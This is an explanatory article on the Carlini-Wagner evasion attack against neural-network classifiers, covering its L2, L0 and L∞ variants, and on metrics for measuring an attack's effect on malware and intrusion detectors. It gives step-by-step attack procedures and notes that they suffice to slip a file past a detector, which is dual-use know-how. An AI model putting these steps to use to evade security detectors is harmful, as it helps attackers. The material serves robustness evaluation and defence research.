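# The Carlini-Wagner attack on classifiers, and how its effect on accuracy and error rates is measured

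## Classifiers, evasion attacks and the four counts behind every error rate

The Carlini-Wagner (CW) attack changes an input very slightly to make a trained classifier give a wrong answer. Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner published it in 2016 and tested it on image classifiers. Other researchers have since used it against network intrusion detectors and malware detectors. They usually report how often the classifier was right before and after the attack and, if the classifier raises alarms, whether it now misses more threats or raises more false alarms.

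### Classifiers and thresholds

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "cat" or "lorry" for a photograph, or "harmless" or "malicious" for a file. Training on correctly labelled examples sets its parameters, the numbers (often millions of them) it uses to compute a score for each class from an input. The classifier then outputs the class with the highest score.

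A classifier can choose between two classes by comparing a single score with a cut-off, called the decision threshold. In the malware example that Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) give in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, a function g gives each file x a score, and the classifier labels x malicious if g(x) is zero or more and legitimate if g(x) is below zero. Whoever runs the detector can raise the cut-off above zero to get fewer alarms, both correct and false, or lower it to get more of both.

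One of the four intrusion detection systems (IDS) that Zenden, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested in *On the Resilience of Machine Learning-Based IDS for Automotive Networks* is an example of how designers choose a threshold in practice. It reads the messages on a car's internal network, predicts the next one, and raises an alarm when the prediction is too far off. The predictor learns only from normal traffic, and the alarm threshold is the 99th percentile of its errors in training. About one normal message in a hundred should then set off an alarm, if later traffic resembles the training traffic.

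### Evasion and its place among attacks on machine learning

In an evasion attack, the attacker changes an input at the time of use so that its score falls on the wrong side of the threshold. The classifier's parameters, threshold and training data stay the same. The altered input is called an adversarial example, and the change added to the original, written δ, is the perturbation. In an image, δ may be a pattern too faint for a viewer to notice. With a malicious file, hiding the change matters less than making sure the file still works. Removing an object from a PDF tends to corrupt the file, so when Biggio and colleagues attacked PDF malware detectors, they let their simulated attacker only add content.

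Evasion is one of several kinds of attack. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sorts attacks on predictive systems partly by the stage at which they happen. An attacker with access to training can poison the model, for instance by adding bad examples to the training data. Once the model is in use, an attacker can try evasion, or try to extract information about the training data or the model itself, which the taxonomy counts as an attack on privacy. Attacks on availability keep other users from getting timely answers, in some cases by increasing the energy and time each answer takes.

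The taxonomy classifies evasion (entry NISTAML.022) as an integrity violation, meaning that the system keeps running but some of its answers are the ones the attacker wanted. It defines evasion as crafting inputs that the model will assign to "an arbitrary class of the attacker's choice", often after only a very small change. Read strictly, that wording covers only targeted attacks, which aim for a chosen class, but Vassilev and colleagues also count untargeted attacks, which aim for any wrong class. With only two classes, there is no difference between them. The taxonomy lists the CW attack among the evasion methods that use optimisation to search for the perturbation.

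Backdoor attacks involve both training and use. The attacker first poisons the training data so that the model learns to react to a trigger, and later presents an input that contains the trigger. A classifier's failure on altered inputs is therefore plain evasion only if nobody tampered with its training.

Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. The CW attack is a white-box attack, which means the attacker has full knowledge of the model, including its parameters. Real attackers will often know less, but evaluators still assume full knowledge. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) argue in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing defences, that a defender cannot reasonably expect the design of a defence to stay secret, and that a model which withstands a fully informed attacker will also withstand a less informed one.

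An attacker without such access can instead build a substitute model, attack that, and try the results on the real target. An adversarial example transfers when it is made against one model but also fools another. Biggio and colleagues trained their substitutes on 100 samples, a fifth as many as the target was trained on, and used the target's answers as labels. The basic version of their attack succeeded only slightly less often than it did with full knowledge of the target.

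Adversarial examples made against one classifier do not always fool others, though. Zenden and colleagues made all of theirs against one simple neural network and then tried them on three other detectors. Altered messages from denial-of-service attacks, which flood the network, transferred well to two of the three. Altered messages from "malfunction" attacks, which imitate one particular message type, fooled none of them. This was partly because these alterations changed only the data part of each message, and one of the detectors uses only the message identifiers, so its input did not change. The prediction-based detector resisted the altered messages in every scenario, probably because it also uses the relations between successive messages, which the alterations left intact.

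### The confusion matrix and the rates built on it

To measure an attack's effect, an evaluator needs the true class of each test input and the classifier's prediction. For a detector, the positive class is the one that should raise an alarm, such as malware or malicious traffic, and everything else is negative. Every input falls into one of four cells, which together form the confusion matrix.

| | Alarm | No alarm |
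|---|---|---|
| **Truly positive (malicious)** | true positive (TP) | false negative (FN), a miss |
| **Truly negative (benign)** | false positive (FP), a false alarm | true negative (TN) |

Most of the usual measures are ratios of these counts.

| Measure | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + FN) | share of all inputs with a right answer |
| False positive rate (FPR) | FP / (FP + TN) | share of benign inputs that raise an alarm |
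| False negative rate (FNR) | FN / (FN + TP) | share of malicious inputs that raise no alarm |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | share of alarms that are justified |
| Recall | TP / (TP + FN) = 1 − FNR | share of malicious inputs that raise an alarm |
| F-score (F1) | 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | harmonic mean of precision and recall |

FPR and FNR each use a single row of the confusion matrix, so they do not depend on the ratio of malicious to benign inputs. Accuracy, precision and F1 use both rows and do depend on that ratio. Zenden and colleagues give the standard warning about accuracy. If 80% of the data is normal and 20% is attack traffic, a model that never detects anything is 80% accurate but has an F1 of 0. F1 is so low because it is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays close to the lower of the two. However, F1 ignores true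 negatives.

An image classifier with a thousand classes has no single positive class, so researchers mostly report accuracy. They can also compute precision, recall and F1 for each class and average them, but the result depends on which kind of average they use.

The area under the curve (AUC) cannot be worked out from the four counts, because it needs the scores. Slide the threshold from the top of the scale to the bottom, plot recall against FPR at every position, and the result is the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area beneath it equals the probability that a randomly drawn positive input scores higher than a randomly drawn negative one, with ties counting half:

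AUC = P(s⁺ > s⁻) + ½ P(s⁺ = s⁻)

Here s⁺ is the score of the positive input and s⁻ is the score of the negative one. An AUC of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 means ranking no better than chance. A strong attack can push the AUC below 0.5, which means the classifier tends to score malicious inputs lower than benign ones.

An attack can greatly increase FNR while barely changing AUC. Suppose every altered malicious file scores just below the threshold, while nearly all benign files score far lower. The detector misses every altered file, but the ranking is almost intact, and a slightly lower threshold would catch them again. Because such a small adjustment can undo an attack that barely crosses the threshold, Biggio and colleagues conclude that an attacker does better to push the score as far down as the permitted change allows. The CW attack's confidence margin setting serves the same purpose.

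Attack success rate describes the attack more than the classifier. It is the number of inputs for which the attack produced the intended wrong answer, divided by the number of inputs attempted. It excludes benign inputs that nobody tried to alter.

### One thousand inputs, attacked in two ways

For example, an evaluator might test a detector on 900 benign and 100 malicious inputs. Before any attack, the detector catches 95 of the malicious inputs and raises 9 false alarms. The evaluator then attacks only the malicious inputs in one test and both classes in another.

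| | Before | After attack on malicious inputs only | After attack on both classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| TP | 95 | 15 | 15 |
| FN | 5 | 85 | 85 |
| FP | 9 | 9 | 800 |
| TN | 891 | 891 | 100 |
| Accuracy | 98.6% | 90.6% | 11.5% |
| FPR | 1.0% | 1.0% | 88.9% |
| FNR | 5.0% | 85.0% | 85.0% |
| Precision | 91.3% | 62.5% | 1.8% |
| F1 | 93.1% | 24.2% | 3.3% |

After the attack on malicious inputs, the detector misses 85 of 100 threats, which makes it close to useless, yet its accuracy drops by only eight points and stays above 90%. The failure is clear from FNR and F1, but not from accuracy alone. Precision also falls, even though the detector raises the same nine false alarms as before, because it now raises only 15 correct alarms instead of 95.

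The FPR stays at 1.0% because it could not do anything else. It depends on the benign inputs alone, and nobody touched them. For the same reason accuracy has a floor. If π is the share of malicious inputs in the test set, then

accuracy = π × (1 − FNR) + (1 − π) × (1 − FPR)

and an attack on malicious inputs can at worst reduce the first term to zero. What remains here is 891 right answers out of 1,000, or 89.1%, even if the attack succeeds every time. The rarer the malicious inputs, the higher the floor. If they made up 1% of the test set and the error rates before the attack were the same, accuracy would start at about 99.0% and could never fall below 98.0%, so a total failure of detection would cost less than one percentage point. Attacking only the benign inputs reverses the picture: FNR stays fixed, and the floor is the 95 malicious inputs that the detector still catches, or 9.5%.

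An attack on both classes removes the floor on accuracy, which can then fall well below what a coin toss would achieve because the attacker steers each input towards the wrong answer. The FNR is 85% in both tests, so the detector misses the same share of threats at 90.6% accuracy as at 11.5%. The difference in accuracy comes entirely from the benign inputs.

Zenden and colleagues saw the one-sided pattern in real data. They altered only attack messages, using the fast gradient sign method, which is older and simpler than the CW attack. Three of the four detectors became markedly worse at detection, while the FPRs showed no significant difference, as the researchers had expected. Because normal traffic was left unaltered, the flat FPR is no evidence that the detectors would cope with changes to it. The test data also held roughly equal numbers of normal and attack messages, which puts the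 accuracy floor near 50% for a detector with few false alarms. An equally successful evasion attack would have lowered accuracy much less on a test set with a realistic, small share of attack messages.

Which inputs to attack depends on the attacker's goal. In malware detection, as Carlini and colleagues point out, defenders may care only about malicious programs that pass as benign. A test that alters only malicious files is then reasonable, but its accuracy figure is not comparable to one from an image experiment in which every input could be attacked.

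### A fair comparison of before and after

A good score on ordinary test data is weak evidence that a classifier will withstand attacks. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails on one input in a billion. A test on a million random inputs has just under a 0.1% chance of revealing the flaw, but an attacker deliberately searches for it. So the evaluator has to measure the classifier with and without the attack, and only the attack should differ between the two measurements.

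That requires, to begin with, the same model on both sides. Zenden and colleagues trained their detectors on 60% of the data, tested them on the remaining two fifths, and then tested the same detectors on copies of those two fifths in which they had altered the attack messages. Later they retrained some of the detectors on adversarial examples and tested again. This measured a defence, and it needs a "before" of its own, because retraining can also change how a model treats ordinary inputs. (For the simplest network it did: the FPR rose a little.)

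The error rates before and after the attack must also be measured on the same inputs, with each altered input paired with its original and failed attempts included. In the example above, the detector still catches 15 malicious inputs after the attack. An evaluator who kept only the successful adversarial examples would report an FNR of 100%, even if the attack was weak.

Error rates also depend on the detector's threshold. Biggio and colleagues report the FNR of each PDF detector at a fixed FPR of 0.5%, as a function of how many keywords the attacker may add to a file, from 0 to 50. The left-hand end of the curve, with zero additions, is the ordinary test result before the attack. Because the benign files never change, holding the FPR constant also holds the threshold constant. Choosing a new threshold after the attack would mix the effect of the attack with the effect of the defender's response.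 The linear detectors, whose score is a weighted sum of keyword counts, missed almost every malicious file after five to ten additions. Each test set held 500 files, about half of them benign, so an FPR of 0.5% corresponds to roughly one file and the threshold depends on very few scores. Averaging over five random splits of the data reduces this problem only partly.

Inputs that the classifier already got wrong need separate treatment. In the example, the detector missed 5 of the 100 malicious inputs before the attack. If the evaluator attacks only the 95 that the detector caught, and 80 of those then evade it, the success rate is 84.2%. Counting all 100 malicious inputs as attempts and every miss as a success gives 85%. The difference is small here because the detector missed few inputs before the attack. With a detector that already misses 40% of malware, an attack that did nothing would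 score 40% by the second method.

Carlini and colleagues note that researchers often require the original input to be classified correctly, but that some papers accept as an adversarial example anything that the model classifies differently from the original. Under the second convention, if a detector missed a malicious file and the perturbation made it flag the file, the attacker would be credited with a success even though the detector's new answer is correct. The simplest remedy is to publish the accuracy on unaltered inputs, which Carlini and colleagues ask for in any case, and to state the denominator of the success rate.

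All these figures have to be reported with the size of the perturbation δ. With no limit on δ, an attacker could replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a lorry, and a change in the classifier's answer would prove nothing. Carlini and colleagues describe two common ways of accounting for size. One is to set a budget ε, allow only altered inputs x′ whose distance D(x, x′) from the original x is within ε, and measure the classifier's worst-case performance. The other is to find the smallest distance at which the classifier gets each input wrong, and report the average or median.

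The CW attack takes the second approach, since it looks for the smallest change that causes a misclassification and sets no fixed limit on the size of that change. For unbounded attacks, Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting the distance instead of the success rate, because a working attack with no limit should eventually succeed on every input. An accuracy of 0% after a CW attack is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how much the attack changed the inputs.

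## How the Carlini-Wagner attack finds a small change that works

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, look for the smallest change to an input that makes a network assign it to a class the attacker chooses. They state this as an optimisation problem, rewrite it in a form that standard software can handle, and solve it in many small steps. The L2 version, which measures a change by its Euclidean length, is the core of the method. The L0 and L∞ versions reuse parts of it.

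### The problem, and why a direct solution fails

Let x be the original input, made up of n values between 0 and 1 (in an image, the brightness of each pixel), and let C(x) be the class that the network assigns to it. The attacker picks a target class t and looks for the perturbation δ that solves

minimise D(x, x + δ)
subject to C(x + δ) = t and x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ⁿ

where D is a distance. The second condition keeps the altered input valid, since no pixel can be darker than black or brighter than white. Szegedy and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, had already posed the problem in this form.

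The condition on the class is hard to handle with gradient descent, which attacks on neural networks usually rely on. In gradient descent, the attacker computes the gradient of some quantity, meaning how fast it changes with each input value, and then moves every value slightly in the direction that lowers the quantity. But C returns a label, and almost any tiny change to a picture of a cat leaves the label at "cat". The gradient is therefore zero and gives no direction to move in, until the input reaches a boundary and the label jumps. *AttackBench*, a benchmark for attacks (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024), uses the calculus term for this and describes the condition as not differentiable.

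Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018) point out in *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* that an attacker with a fixed budget has an easier task than one seeking the smallest change that works. With a fixed budget, the attacker can keep lowering the probability of the right class and, whenever a step exceeds the budget, move back to the nearest permitted point. There is no similarly simple way to move to the nearest input that the classifier mislabels.

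### A penalty in place of the condition

Carlini and Wagner replace the condition with a function f that is zero or negative exactly when the network assigns the target class, and they add f to the distance. For the L2 version, this gives

minimise ‖δ‖² + c · f(x + δ), subject to x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ⁿ

The positive trade-off constant c is the weight on fooling the classifier. If c is too small, the perturbation that minimises the objective is short but fails to change the class. If c is very large, the distance has almost no effect on the optimisation.

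They build f from the logits, the raw scores that the network computes for each class before it turns them into probabilities. Writing Z(x′)ᵢ for the logit of class i on the altered input x′,

f(x′) = max( max over i ≠ t of Z(x′)ᵢ − Z(x′)ₜ , −κ )

The inner maximum selects the largest logit among the classes other than the target. The difference between that logit and the target's is positive while another class scores higher, zero at a tie, and negative once the target scores highest. The outer maximum stops f from falling below −κ, where κ is the confidence margin. At κ = 0, the value in most of the paper's experiments, f becomes flat once the target's logit matches the largest of the others. From then on, only the distance term has a gradient, and minimizing it moves the input back towards the original. With a larger κ, f keeps falling until the target's logit exceeds every other by κ.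 This produces a more confident error, which is more likely to transfer to another model, but it requires a larger perturbation.

For an attacker who will accept any wrong class, Rony and colleagues give the untargeted form

f(x′) = max( Z(x′)ᵧ − max over i ≠ y of Z(x′)ᵢ , −κ )

where y is the original label. Carlini and Wagner leave untargeted attacks out of their paper. An attacker can always run the targeted attack once for each wrong class and keep the closest result, which takes longer but is often more accurate.

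Carlini and Wagner call the penalised problem equivalent to the original, in the sense that some value of c gives both the same optimal solution. Vakanski's (2024) lecture slides, *Evasion Attacks against White-box Machine Learning Models*, describe the penalised version as an approximation. The equivalence concerns the optimum, which gradient descent on a neural network may never reach. Szegedy and colleagues had similarly noted that their own penalty method would be exact if the loss were convex (bowl-shaped, with no separate dips to get caught in), but that the losses of neural networks generally are not.

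### A case small enough to solve by hand

A linear classifier with two features and two classes has no separate dips, so it shows what the penalty does when nothing goes wrong. Suppose the current class's logit exceeds the target's by the margin

m(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 3.5

At the input (0.9, 0.8) the margin is 2.7 + 3.2 − 3.5 = 2.4. It falls fastest in the direction (−3, −4), at a rate of √(3² + 4²) = 5 per unit of distance. The nearest point on the boundary is therefore 2.4 / 5 = 0.48 away, at (0.9 − 0.288, 0.8 − 0.384) = (0.612, 0.416).

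With κ = 0, f(x′) is the larger of the margin and zero. While the margin is positive, the gradient of ‖δ‖² + c · f(x + δ) is 2δ + c(3, 4), which is zero at δ = −(c/2)(3, 4). So the best perturbation for a given c has length 2.5c and lowers the margin by 12.5c, until the margin reaches zero.

| c | Perturbation δ | Distance | Margin left | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | (−0.150, −0.200) | 0.25 | 1.15 | class unchanged |
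| 0.192 | (−0.288, −0.384) | 0.48 | 0 | just reaches the boundary |
| 1 | (−0.288, −0.384) | 0.48 | 0 | stays at the boundary |

At c = 0.1, going all the way to the boundary would cost 0.48² = 0.2304. Stopping after 0.25 costs only 0.25² + 0.1 × 1.15 = 0.1775, so the minimum lies there and the attack fails. Raising c beyond 0.192 changes nothing here, because f is flat past the boundary. (On the boundary itself the two logits tie, so a real attack has to go a hair further.)

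With κ = 1, the margin has to fall to −1. That takes a distance of (2.4 + 1) / 5 = 0.68, 42% more than the distance needed just to change the predicted class, and c must be at least 0.272. The attack ends at (0.492, 0.256).

The effects of c and κ depend on the scale of the model's logits. Multiplying both logits by ten leaves the classifier's decisions unchanged, and the nearest input that flips the decision is still 0.48 away. But the smallest working c becomes 0.0192, and κ = 1 adds only 0.02 to the distance instead of 0.20. Readers can therefore tell little about an attack's strength from "κ = 1" unless they also know the scale of the logits.

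### Why logits work better than probabilities

A network turns its logits into probabilities with the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by their sum. In the example, the target class starts with a probability of 1 / (1 + e^2.4), or about 8%. Multiplying the logits by ten lowers this to about 4 × 10⁻¹¹. Small changes to the input then barely affect the probability, so an attack that follows its slope has little to guide it, even though the boundary has not moved.

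Carlini and Wagner compared seven candidates for f, each with three ways of keeping pixel values in range. They ran every combination on 1,000 random instances from MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. The table gives the mean L2 distance, with the success rate in brackets. The target classes were drawn at random from the incorrect classes, which Carlini and Wagner call the average case.

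| | Quantity in f | Change of variables | Clipping inside f | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f1 | cross-entropy | 4.35 (100%) | 5.21 (100%) | 4.11 (100%) |
| f2 | strongest rival's probability minus the target's, not below zero | 3.22 (44%) | 8.99 (63%) | 15.06 (74%) |
| f3 | smoothed version of f2 | 3.47 (44%) | 9.55 (63%) | 15.84 (74%) |
| f4 | how far the target's probability falls short of 0.5 | 4.03 (55%) | 7.49 (71%) | 7.60 (71%) |
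| f5 | logarithm of the target's probability, sign reversed and shifted | 3.58 (100%) | 4.20 (100%) | 3.47 (100%) |
| f6 | strongest rival's logit minus the target's, not below zero | 3.47 (100%) | 4.11 (100%) | 3.41 (100%) |
| f7 | smoothed version of f6 | 3.53 (100%) | 4.14 (100%) | 3.43 (100%) |

The attack uses f6, with −κ in place of zero as the lower limit. With the change of variables, f2 had a lower mean distance than f6, 3.22 against 3.47, but these means cover only successful attacks, and f2 failed in 56% of cases, probably the hard ones. When the attacker could choose the easiest target for each image, f2 succeeded 80% of the time, and its mean distance was 4.55, against 1.94 for f6. With the hardest target, f2 succeeded only 18% of the time, while f6 still always succeeded.

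Cross-entropy, the standard loss for training classifiers, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to a chosen class. Most earlier attacks used it. Carlini and Wagner call it the worst performer, a judgment slightly harsher than their figures support. Attacks using cross-entropy never failed, and with the change of variables their perturbations were about a quarter longer than those of f6. The functions that use plain probabilities, f2 to f4, did much worse.

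To explain the differences, Carlini and Wagner followed the straight line from an original image to its adversarial example. They did this for the first 1,000 test images of MNIST and of CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The target's logit changed almost linearly along the line, with a correlation above 0.9. The target's probability must therefore follow an S-shaped curve, almost flat around the original image and steep near the boundary. Carlini and Wagner gave the average gradient of f1 as about 2⁻²⁰ around the original image and 2⁻¹ at the nearest adversarial example, which is roughly half a million times larger.

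No single c suits both ends of such a curve. To move the input out of the flat region, c must exceed the inverse of the gradient, which here is about a million. Once the input has left that region, the same c makes f far outweigh the distance term, and gradient descent moves in whatever direction lowers f fastest. When Carlini and Wagner let c range from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10¹⁰, the average c for f4 was 10⁶. With a difference of logits, the slope stays roughly constant, so the two terms stay in balance.

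The function f5 works well even though it starts from a probability. This fits this account, because probabilities are a problem for the attack only where their slope vanishes. The logarithm in f5 undoes the exponential in the softmax. When one rival class dominates, the negative logarithm of the target's probability is almost exactly the rival's logit minus the target's logit, which is f6.

Rony and colleagues add two practical objections to cross-entropy. The first is that it has no upper bound, so it can outweigh the distance term. The second is that it often starts out tiny, because a trained network gives the correct class a probability very close to 1, and then grows by several orders of magnitude during the attack, which makes it hard to choose a step size. Vanishing gradients are still the usual reason given for using the CW loss, for example in *A Unified Perspective on Adversarial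 Membership Manipulation in Vision Models* (2026).

### Keeping every value in range

The attack must still satisfy the condition x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ⁿ. Projection, the simplest of the three methods in the table, takes an ordinary step and then resets any value below 0 to 0 and any value above 1 to 1. This can interfere with optimisers that carry information over from one step to the next, because that information doesn't account for the reset.

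Clipping inside f leaves the stored values unchanged and limits only the values passed to the network. A stored value can therefore drift well above 1. The network then receives 1 even if the stored value rises or falls a little, so the gradient with respect to that value is zero, and gradient descent cannot lower it even where a lower value would help.

The change of variables removes the condition altogether. The attacker optimises a new variable w, which can take any value, and sets

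xᵢ + δᵢ = ½(tanh(wᵢ) + 1)

The function tanh lies between −1 and 1, so the right-hand side always lies between 0 and 1. To start from the original image, the attacker sets w = arctanh(2x − 1). *Visual CoT Makes VLMs Smarter but More Fragile* (2025) includes this step in its own variant of the attack. In the two-feature example, the input (0.9, 0.8) becomes w = (1.099, 0.693), and the attack ends at w = (0.228, −0.170), which converts back to (0.612, 0.416).

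A pixel that is exactly black or white would need an infinite w, so Carlini and Wagner use a factor slightly larger than ½. The pixel value x′ also barely changes with w near black or white. Its rate of change is 2x′(1 − x′), which is 0.5 for mid-grey and 0.18 at a brightness of 0.9.

For f6 in the table, the change of variables (3.47) and projection (3.41) did about equally well, while clipping did worse (4.11). The main advantage of the change of variables is that it works with any optimiser. Carlini and Wagner mostly use Adam, which adjusts the step size for each variable according to its recent gradients. Plain gradient descent and gradient descent with momentum found equally good adversarial examples but needed considerably more steps. Adam reached 95% of the optimum within 1,000 steps in 92% of cases, and they ran it for 10,000 steps to be safe.

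### The search for c, restarts and rounding

In the linear example, all values of c above 0.192 worked equally well. On a real network, too large a c can make the perturbation longer than necessary, because the direction in which f falls fastest at the start of the search may not lead to the nearest boundary. Carlini and Wagner tried values of c from 0.01 to 100 with f6 on MNIST. The attack rarely succeeded when c was below 0.1. It always succeeded when c was above 1, but the perturbations were longer.

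Carlini and Wagner use the smallest c that works. They find it with a modified binary search, which raises c after a failure and lowers it after a success. In the two-feature example, the search might try 0.1, which fails, then 0.2, which works, then 0.15 and 0.175, which both fail, and so close in on 0.192. In 70% of cases, the resulting distance was within 5% of what the best c would have given, and in 98% it was within 30%. When comparing the seven functions, they allowed 20 search steps of 10,000 iterations each, or 200,000 iterations for a single input and target.

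The search for c has to start over for every input. When Rony and colleagues ran the attack on MNIST, the best c ranged from about 0.0005 (2⁻¹¹) to 32 (2⁵), and it tended to be higher for networks trained on adversarial examples. An evaluator who fixes c to save time will therefore fail to fool the network on some inputs and alter others more than necessary. Both errors make the network look more robust than it is.

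Even with a good c, gradient descent can settle in a local minimum, a point where every small step increases the value being minimized, although lower values exist elsewhere. Carlini and Wagner therefore also start from several random points near the original image. They draw these points from a ball whose radius is the distance from that image to the closest adversarial example found so far.

The last step is rounding. The optimiser treats brightness as a continuous number, but an image file stores whole numbers from 0 to 255. The point (0.612, 0.416) becomes (156/255, 106/255), which gives a margin of −0.002, so the attack still works. With 157 in place of 156, the margin would be +0.010 and the attack would fail. When rounding spoils an example, Carlini and Wagner change one pixel value at a time until the attack works again, which never failed in their tests. Earlier work could mostly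 ignore rounding, because it barely affects an attack that shifts every pixel by 10% of the brightness range.

### The L2 attack step by step

Put together, the procedure for one input x and one target class t is as follows.

1. Choose the confidence margin κ and a first value for c.
2. Set w = arctanh(2x − 1), with a small adjustment for values of exactly 0 or 1.
3. Compute the altered input x′ = ½(tanh(w) + 1) and run the network on it to obtain the logits Z(x′).
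4. Compute ‖x′ − x‖² + c · f(x′) and its gradient with respect to w.
5. If the target's logit leads all others by at least κ, and x′ is closer to x than any earlier success, store x′.
6. Let Adam update w, and return to step 3 until the iterations run out (10,000 in the paper's comparison).
7. Lower c if this run succeeded and raise it if it failed. Return to step 2 until the search steps run out (20 in the comparison).
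8. Optionally, repeat the search from random starting points near x.
9. Round the closest stored x′ to whole pixel values, and repair it if rounding has undone the attack.

Step 5 matters because the last x′ of a run is not necessarily the best one. Cinà and colleagues note that many attack implementations return the last one anyway, so their benchmark keeps its own record of the best example each attack finds.

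### How close the attack comes to the true minimum

The distance the attack reports is an upper limit on the minimum, because a shorter perturbation may also succeed. Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, measured how far the reported distance was from the true minimum. They used Reluplex, a program that can prove that a network has no adversarial example within a given distance. Starting from the CW result, they ran a binary search until they knew the true minimum to within 0.001.

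Proving that a change is the smallest possible is feasible only for tiny networks. The network tested had three layers of 24 hidden neurons and was 97% accurate on MNIST. Ten images, each with all nine wrong targets, gave 90 cases. Under the L∞ distance, Reluplex finished on 38 of them, where the changes found by CW averaged 0.042 and the true minimum averaged 0.038. Averaged over the cases, the minimum was 11.6% smaller than the CW result. For a version of the network trained on adversarial examples, Reluplex finished on 81 cases and the average difference was again 11.6%.

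In many cases the attack missed by more than these averages, and the true minimum was 30% or 40% closer to the original input than the attack's best example. Gradient descent had first moved away from the nearest adversarial example and then settled in a worse local minimum. A small initial step in the right direction led it to the true minimum, but Carlini, Katz and colleagues could only take that step because they already knew where the minimum was. Random steps did not help much, which casts some doubt on the value of random restarts.

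The evidence covers adaptations of the attack to L∞ and L1 (the sum of all changes), but not the L2 version. On the ordinary network, the cases that Reluplex finished also had shorter distances than the rest. Still, an average gap of about a tenth is small, so a CW distance is a reasonable estimate of how much change a network can withstand, though not a guarantee for an individual input.

### The L0 version

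The L0 distance is the number of pixels that change, however much each one changes. This count changes only in whole numbers, so it has no useful gradient. Carlini and Wagner therefore run the L2 attack repeatedly, letting it change fewer pixels each time.

At first the L2 attack may alter every pixel. Once it has found an adversarial example x + δ, the algorithm computes the gradient g of f at that point. The product gᵢδᵢ estimates how much changing pixel i lowered f. The algorithm restores the pixel that contributed least, holds it at its original value, and runs the L2 attack again on the others. It repeats this until the L2 attack can no longer succeed, then returns the last successful example.

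In the two-feature example, the L2 attack lowers the margin by 3 × 0.288 = 0.864 through x₁ and by 4 × 0.384 = 1.536 through x₂. The algorithm freezes x₁, which contributes less. It then has to lower the margin through x₂ alone, which drops from 0.8 to 0.2. Freezing x₂ as well would leave nothing to change, so the attack ends with one altered feature. Changing one feature instead of two increases the Euclidean distance from 0.48 to 0.60.

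Carlini and Wagner found that freezing the pixel with the smallest change, a simpler rule, led to 1.5 times as many altered pixels as their own. Their rule doesn't guarantee the smallest possible set of altered pixels either. It stops when it can remove no more pixels from its current set, but an entirely different, smaller set might also work.

The algorithm starts c at a very low value, such as 10⁻⁴, and doubles it until the L2 attack succeeds, but gives up if c exceeds a limit such as 10¹⁰. Each round starts from the previous round's solution, since freezing one more pixel usually changes the solution very little. This makes the L0 attack about as fast as a single-start L2 attack on MNIST and CIFAR-10, but it is still much slower on ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in a thousand classes.

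### The L∞ version

The L∞ distance is the largest change to any single value. It has a gradient almost everywhere, but that gradient is misleading. Suppose one pixel has changed by 0.5 and another by just under 0.5. The distance depends only on the first, so the optimiser reduces the first and may increase the second. The second is then the larger change, so the next step reduces it and may increase the first. The search can alternate like this without making progress.

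Carlini and Wagner therefore penalise every change that exceeds a limit τ, and minimise

c · f(x + δ) + Σᵢ max(|δᵢ| − τ, 0)

The limit τ starts at 1, which allows any change. If all changes in a round stay below τ, the algorithm multiplies τ by 0.9 and runs again from its current solution. Otherwise it stops. It chooses c by repeated doubling, as in the L0 version.

In the two-feature example, the larger of the two changes must be at least 2.4 / 7 = 0.343, which is achieved when both features fall by the same amount. The limit τ shrinks by a tenth of its current value at each step, from 1 to 0.9 to 0.81 and so on. After ten reductions, τ is 0.349 and a solution within the limit still exists, but at the next value, 0.314, none does. The attack can therefore return a change slightly larger than necessary.

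For the same small problem, the L2 version gives (0.612, 0.416), the L0 version gives (0.9, 0.2) and the L∞ version gives roughly (0.557, 0.457). The smallest change therefore depends on the distance chosen. Carlini and Wagner take no position on which distance best matches human perception.

### Older attacks and the cost in time

The L2 attack's closest predecessor is the method of Szegedy and colleagues, usually called L-BFGS after its optimiser, which can handle range limits directly. Like the L2 attack, it minimises a weighted sum of distance and loss and searches for the weight, but its usual loss is cross-entropy. *Feature Squeezing* (2017), which tests a defence against the CW attack, attributes the attack's smaller perturbations to improvements such as the logit-based objective and the binary search for the constant.

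The fast gradient sign method is quick but doesn't search for the smallest change that works. It computes the gradient of the loss once and shifts every pixel by the same amount ε, up or down according to the gradient's sign. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) notes that training on L-BFGS examples had been impractical because the optimisation took so much computation. On a linear classifier, one step in the direction of the signs is the best possible L∞ attack, and in the two-feature example it succeeds once ε reaches 0.343. On a neural network, the gradient changes as the input changes, so an iterative version takes many small steps and keeps the total change within ε.

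The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) minimises the number of altered pixels. Starting with none altered, it uses gradients to find the pair of pixels that most raises the target class relative to the others, changes that pair, and repeats. The CW L0 attack instead starts with all pixels in the set it may change and removes pixels from that set. Carlini and Wagner could not run JSMA on ImageNet because each image, at the size they used, has 268,203 values, and checking every pair would take about 2³⁶ operations per step.

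DeepFool, an untargeted attack for the L2 distance, treats the network as linear around the current point and computes the nearest boundary under that assumption. It steps towards that boundary and repeats the calculation until the class changes. It would solve the two-feature example in one step. According to *QShield* (2026), DeepFool's perturbations are often orders of magnitude smaller than those of the fast gradient sign method.

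The CW attack generally finds closer examples than these methods, but it takes longer. Carlini and Wagner report that their L2 and L∞ attacks were typically 10 to 100 times slower than earlier ones, though only about 10 times slower than iterative gradient sign. Their L0 attack was 2 to 10 times slower than a version of JSMA that they had optimised. They left out exact times because some of the programs processed hundreds of images in parallel and others did not. None of the attacks took more than a few minutes per input, which is fast enough for someone who wants to get one file past a detector.

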